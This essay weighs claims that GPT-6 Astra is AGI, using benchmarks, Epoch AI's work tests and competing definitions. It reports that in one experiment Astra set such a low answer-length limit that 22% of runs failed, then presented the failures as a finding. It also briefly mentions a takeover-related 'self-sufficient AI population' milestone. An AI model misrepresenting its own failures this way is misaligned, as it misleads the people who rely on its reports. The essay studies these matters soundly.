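Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But if each company picks its own auditor, the auditor has a reason not to displease the company. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors and having companies pay for them through a common fund. It could also require companies to send it the unredacted report, so that it could still act on trade secrets removed from the public version.

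## Judging a claim of AGI: the case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days, its president said that the AGI era had begun, and the head of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. Neither remark was a formal declaration that a panel or regulator had to check, but there is enough public evidence about Astra for anyone to try. A sound judgement takes five steps:

1. Name the definition and settle whatever its wording leaves open. For OpenAI's charter, for example, the judge has to decide whether physical work counts.
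2. Name the exact system, including the model version, the harness, the amount of computation and any active safeguards.
3. Fix the required reliability before looking at the results. A system that succeeds once in four attempts may be good enough for a hacker but useless to an accountant.
4. Gather evidence for each condition of the definition separately. If a system has to meet every condition, one clear failure refutes the claim, but no single success confirms it.
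5. Report which conditions lack evidence, and leave the verdict open if the missing results could change it.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected people to later date AGI's creation to about this time, and thought "it might be about this model". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes a firmer remark: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

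Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was more direct, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he also promised many more chips. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and Huang plainly had one.

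As the AGI Society points out, neither man gave a definition. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang had defined AGI in March as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but didn't mention this definition in September. Nobody had yet seen an AI agent build such a company by itself.

Huang's claim is about one model, so tests of Astra could refute it under a given definition. Brockman could still be right if Astra failed every test and its successor passed, because his claim is about a period. OpenAI doesn't call Astra an AGI in its launch announcement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed the term as "irrelevant marketing".

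### Which system, with which harness

Astra can easily get credit for another system's work. That September OpenAI also announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra only formalised and verified it. The same mistake can also make Astra look worse. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He described spending three hours supervising an AI while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but that AI was GPT-5.6, not Astra.

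The published numbers can change too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered figures. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Anyone judging a claim should keep a dated copy of the evidence.

The harness made the largest difference on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that Brockman emphasised. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses:

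- The standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between requests, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write. Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting.
- The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 99.9%, at a lower reasoning setting.

With the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning turned off.

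ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also gives the fairest comparison between companies. But if capability means what a system can do when people set it up well, the adapter result is the better measure of Astra. People playing the games remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so it seems odd to require a machine to play without doing so. The 62.7% score is still useful to a customer whose software discards the reasoning.

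ARC Prize had earlier tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison slightly favors the humans, because the median leaves out people who never finished. But counting actions leaves out the thinking between them, and Astra's run cost more than $17,000 in computation.

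These results are strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar rules quickly. They don't show that it can learn any skill a person can, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. After Astra got one, the organization said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

### From hard mathematics to ordinary work

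Astra's scores on other benchmarks vary widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (professional work). Each is Astra's best score across reasoning settings, so a user who picks one setting for everything may get worse results.

The spread suggests that Astra is uneven, but it doesn't show where Astra falls below people. OpenAI's tables give no human scores, so 41.4% might be better than most professionals would manage, or much worse. It was still the highest score in the comparison, and more than twice that of OpenAI's previous model. Astra also looks uneven when compared with other models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that Astra led overall on Epoch AI's general index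 of AI capabilities and set a record in mathematics, but was behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

The required reliability can also change the result. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. If every attempt had an independent 88% chance of success, Astra would have solved 99.98% within four (1 − 0.12^4), so it seems to have had persistent trouble with a few tasks. The four-attempt rate matters more for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, while the first-attempt rate matters more for an employer who wants to use the first answer.

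Some tests do compare models with people. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Astra won 98% of its games of the strategy video game Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty it won 17%, against an estimated 85% for the best human players. The models might have learned about the original game in training, so researchers also tested them on its 2026 sequel. Astra won 35% of those games at the hardest difficulty, compared with about 95% for the best human players. Failing to match the best players doesn't rule out AGI under most definitions, but it would count against a claim of superintelligence.

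#### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff then graded the results against the standards they apply to colleagues' work.

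Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. None of the work was good enough to accept without changes. In one experiment, Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A human researcher who did that would need close supervision, however good the rest of the work was.

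The test is small, and Epoch AI's choice of tasks made total failure more likely. Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. That is reasonable for a test meant to track progress, but the results can't be used to estimate how much of Epoch AI's work AI can't do. A skilled outsider might also fail some of the tasks on the first attempt.

Newer models didn't change the overall result. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch AI's general index, so ranking at the top of such an index doesn't mean that a model can do a particular organisation's work.

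#### Older tests

The AGI Society tried to fill the gap left by Brockman and Huang by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These tests include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test, in which it must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. For both, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. A new model can usually do what its predecessors could, but the society assumed this about Astra and did not show it.

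Other tests on the list include the Wozniak Coffee Test, which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which requires it to do the jobs that people do. Astra has no body, so it would need a robot to take the coffee test. The society concludes that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

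### The same evidence under different definitions

The verdicts below are for Astra with the harness its developer provides. To meet a requirement, Astra must succeed at the first attempt more often than not, unless the definition sets a higher standard. Most of the verdicts are judgements from incomplete evidence.

| Definition | Most relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Astra met Epoch AI's standard for employees on none of 11 tasks | Probably not met |
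| Levels of AGI: Emerging | Morris and colleagues already gave this rating to the leading models of 2023 | Met |
| Levels of AGI: Competent | Few of the results compare Astra with a sample of skilled adults | Undecided |
| Psychometric definition | It requires full marks in all ten domains, including storing new memories | Probably not met; undecided if written notes count as memory |
| Skill acquisition | Astra learned one kind of game with fewer actions than the typical successful player | Undecided beyond such games |
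| One-second and one-minute AGI | Ngo thought the systems of 2023 had reached the first and were close to the second | Probably met |
| One-hour AGI | Astra does very well on exams, but few tests compare it with experts given an hour | Probably met |
| One-day AGI | Its time horizon is about a working week, mostly on software, but it does badly on open-ended work | Undecided |
| One-month and one-year AGI | Even on software, its time horizon is well short of a month | Probably not met |

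A system without a body could still meet the charter's definition, because office work might make up more than half of all work in a rich country, measured by pay. Epoch AI's results are the more serious problem for Astra, because they come from the kind of work that should suit it best. But one research organisation is a tiny sample of the economy, and a fair test would need tasks from many occupations. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that the charter also makes a value judgement, because wages, laws and institutions affect which work counts as economically valuable.

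Under the psychometric definition, the main dispute is about memory. In Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't accept this as a substitute for storing new memories. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system remembers through its weights or a written scratchpad is a detail, as long as it can learn and adapt to the user. If he is right, Astra could earn points for memory, but measuring how many would require a test lasting weeks.

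Whether Astra learns new skills as efficiently as the median human depends on how much of its training counts as experience. ARC Prize counts only the actions taken in each game. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet first. An adult also brings decades of experience to a new game, but Astra has read far more than any person. If all that reading counts, Astra is probably a much less efficient learner than the median human.

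Halperin looks for evidence of AGI in interest rates, which is a test of impact. He expects every extra percentage point of economic growth to raise real interest rates by about one point, so growth of 10% would raise them to nearly 10%. Real rates had risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release added very little. This suggests investors didn't expect Astra to transform the economy soon, though they could be wrong.

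### Has AGI arrived?

#### It came with the first language models

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued that language models were general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In his view, generality is separate from level of intelligence, so the first large language models were general even though they were not very capable. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. Predicting the next word well requires a model to learn a great deal about the world, so training on this one task produces a wide range of abilities.

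One objection is that language and thought are separate in humans, since people who lose their speech through brain damage can still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't have this clean separation. He seems right that these models were general in a way that earlier AI wasn't, which is also roughly what the rating of Emerging AGI means. But if the first language models qualify as AGI, the term can't distinguish Astra from a chatbot that often gets arithmetic wrong.

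#### It has arrived now

The best argument for Brockman's claim is that the exact model hardly matters, because AI has improved so quickly that if Astra falls just short of a sensible definition of AGI, its successor will probably meet it. He also argues that computer use has made AI much more general. Earlier systems could work only with software that somebody had specially connected to them, whereas Astra can look at a screen and use almost any program a person can.

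But Brockman offers no evidence about where "most people's" threshold lies. The experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a few months earlier gave a median date of 2050 for their version of AGI. Either Astra was far ahead of their expectations or their threshold was much higher than his.

Other defenders of the claim accuse critics of moving the goalposts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* notes that Marcus helped develop the psychometric definition but answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The accusation is partly fair, because Marcus chose the harder of two standards he had helped to write. But he didn't invent a harder test after seeing Astra, since the bet dates from 2024.

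The business professor Ethan Mollick made a more careful claim about a later model, Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer, and judges that the model is "almost" there. He also says what his definition leaves out, including physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. Unlike with Huang's claim, readers can tell what Mollick means, even if they disagree with him.

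#### It has not arrived

Marcus replied to Huang that he had given "no evidence and no definitions". This is a good objection to the announcement, but it doesn't settle whether Astra meets a particular definition. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures would rule out AGI only under definitions that require every human ability. Ngo's definition and OpenAI's charter both require only "most" tasks, so a system could meet either and still fail at a few tasks that a child can do.

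Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. The first point is a strange argument against AGI, because a machine that could do everything a leading researcher can, only faster, would meet many definitions of the term. It is also hard to reconcile with Astra's help in proving that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, when the best earlier bound was 240. Creativity is a better objection, but Goertzel would need to specify what kind of work would show it.

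An earlier dispute over Claude Opus 4.5 produced a more precise argument. The policy writer Dean Ball had argued that the model more or less qualified as AGI, at least by the wording of OpenAI's charter. Ajeya Cotra replied in Planned Obsolescence that the model still couldn't do some useful cognitive work, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She argued that AI agents were worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. She thought this explained why they could beat experts at a single well-defined task and still fail at long, open-ended projects.

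Cotra's evidence was about a model from 2025, so it can't settle the question for Astra. But Epoch AI's results fit the same pattern. Astra and its rivals did better at programming and data analysis than at designing experiments and interpreting the results. This makes her argument the strongest of the four. It identifies specific abilities that testers can measure, and a future model could make it outdated.

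### Whether to keep the term

Cotra tries to avoid the word AGI, and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that everyone should drop it. Toner compares AGI to a cloud. When AI was far from meeting any definition, people could point at the cloud without agreeing on its edges. Today's systems are inside the cloud, because they meet some definitions but fall well short of others. AI abilities are so uneven that years could pass between the first definition being met and the last. Two people can therefore agree that AGI will change everything while imagining completely different systems.

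Toner suggests naming the specific change that matters, such as AI that fully automates AI research or AI that is as adaptable as a human worker. Cotra proposes a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that, with the chips, power stations and robots they need, could keep running and copying themselves if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The milestone is demanding because the systems would have to mine materials, build chip factories and repair power lines. It is also relevant to the danger she studies, since AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain their own hardware would soon stop working too.

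These alternatives still need careful definitions. Anthropic and METR found it hard to tell whether AI had doubled the pace of research, even with a written threshold and internal data. People will also have to keep interpreting the word AGI as long as it remains in OpenAI's charter and in American defence law. But Toner's advice seems right for new rules and forecasts, where writers can choose their own terms.

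OpenAI's decisions about Astra support her case. The company announced that the model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which it had earlier been unable to rule out. Expert testers had found that, without its usual safeguards, Astra could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in well-defended browsers. OpenAI therefore released a version that refuses to write working exploits. It didn't need to decide first whether Astra was an AGI.
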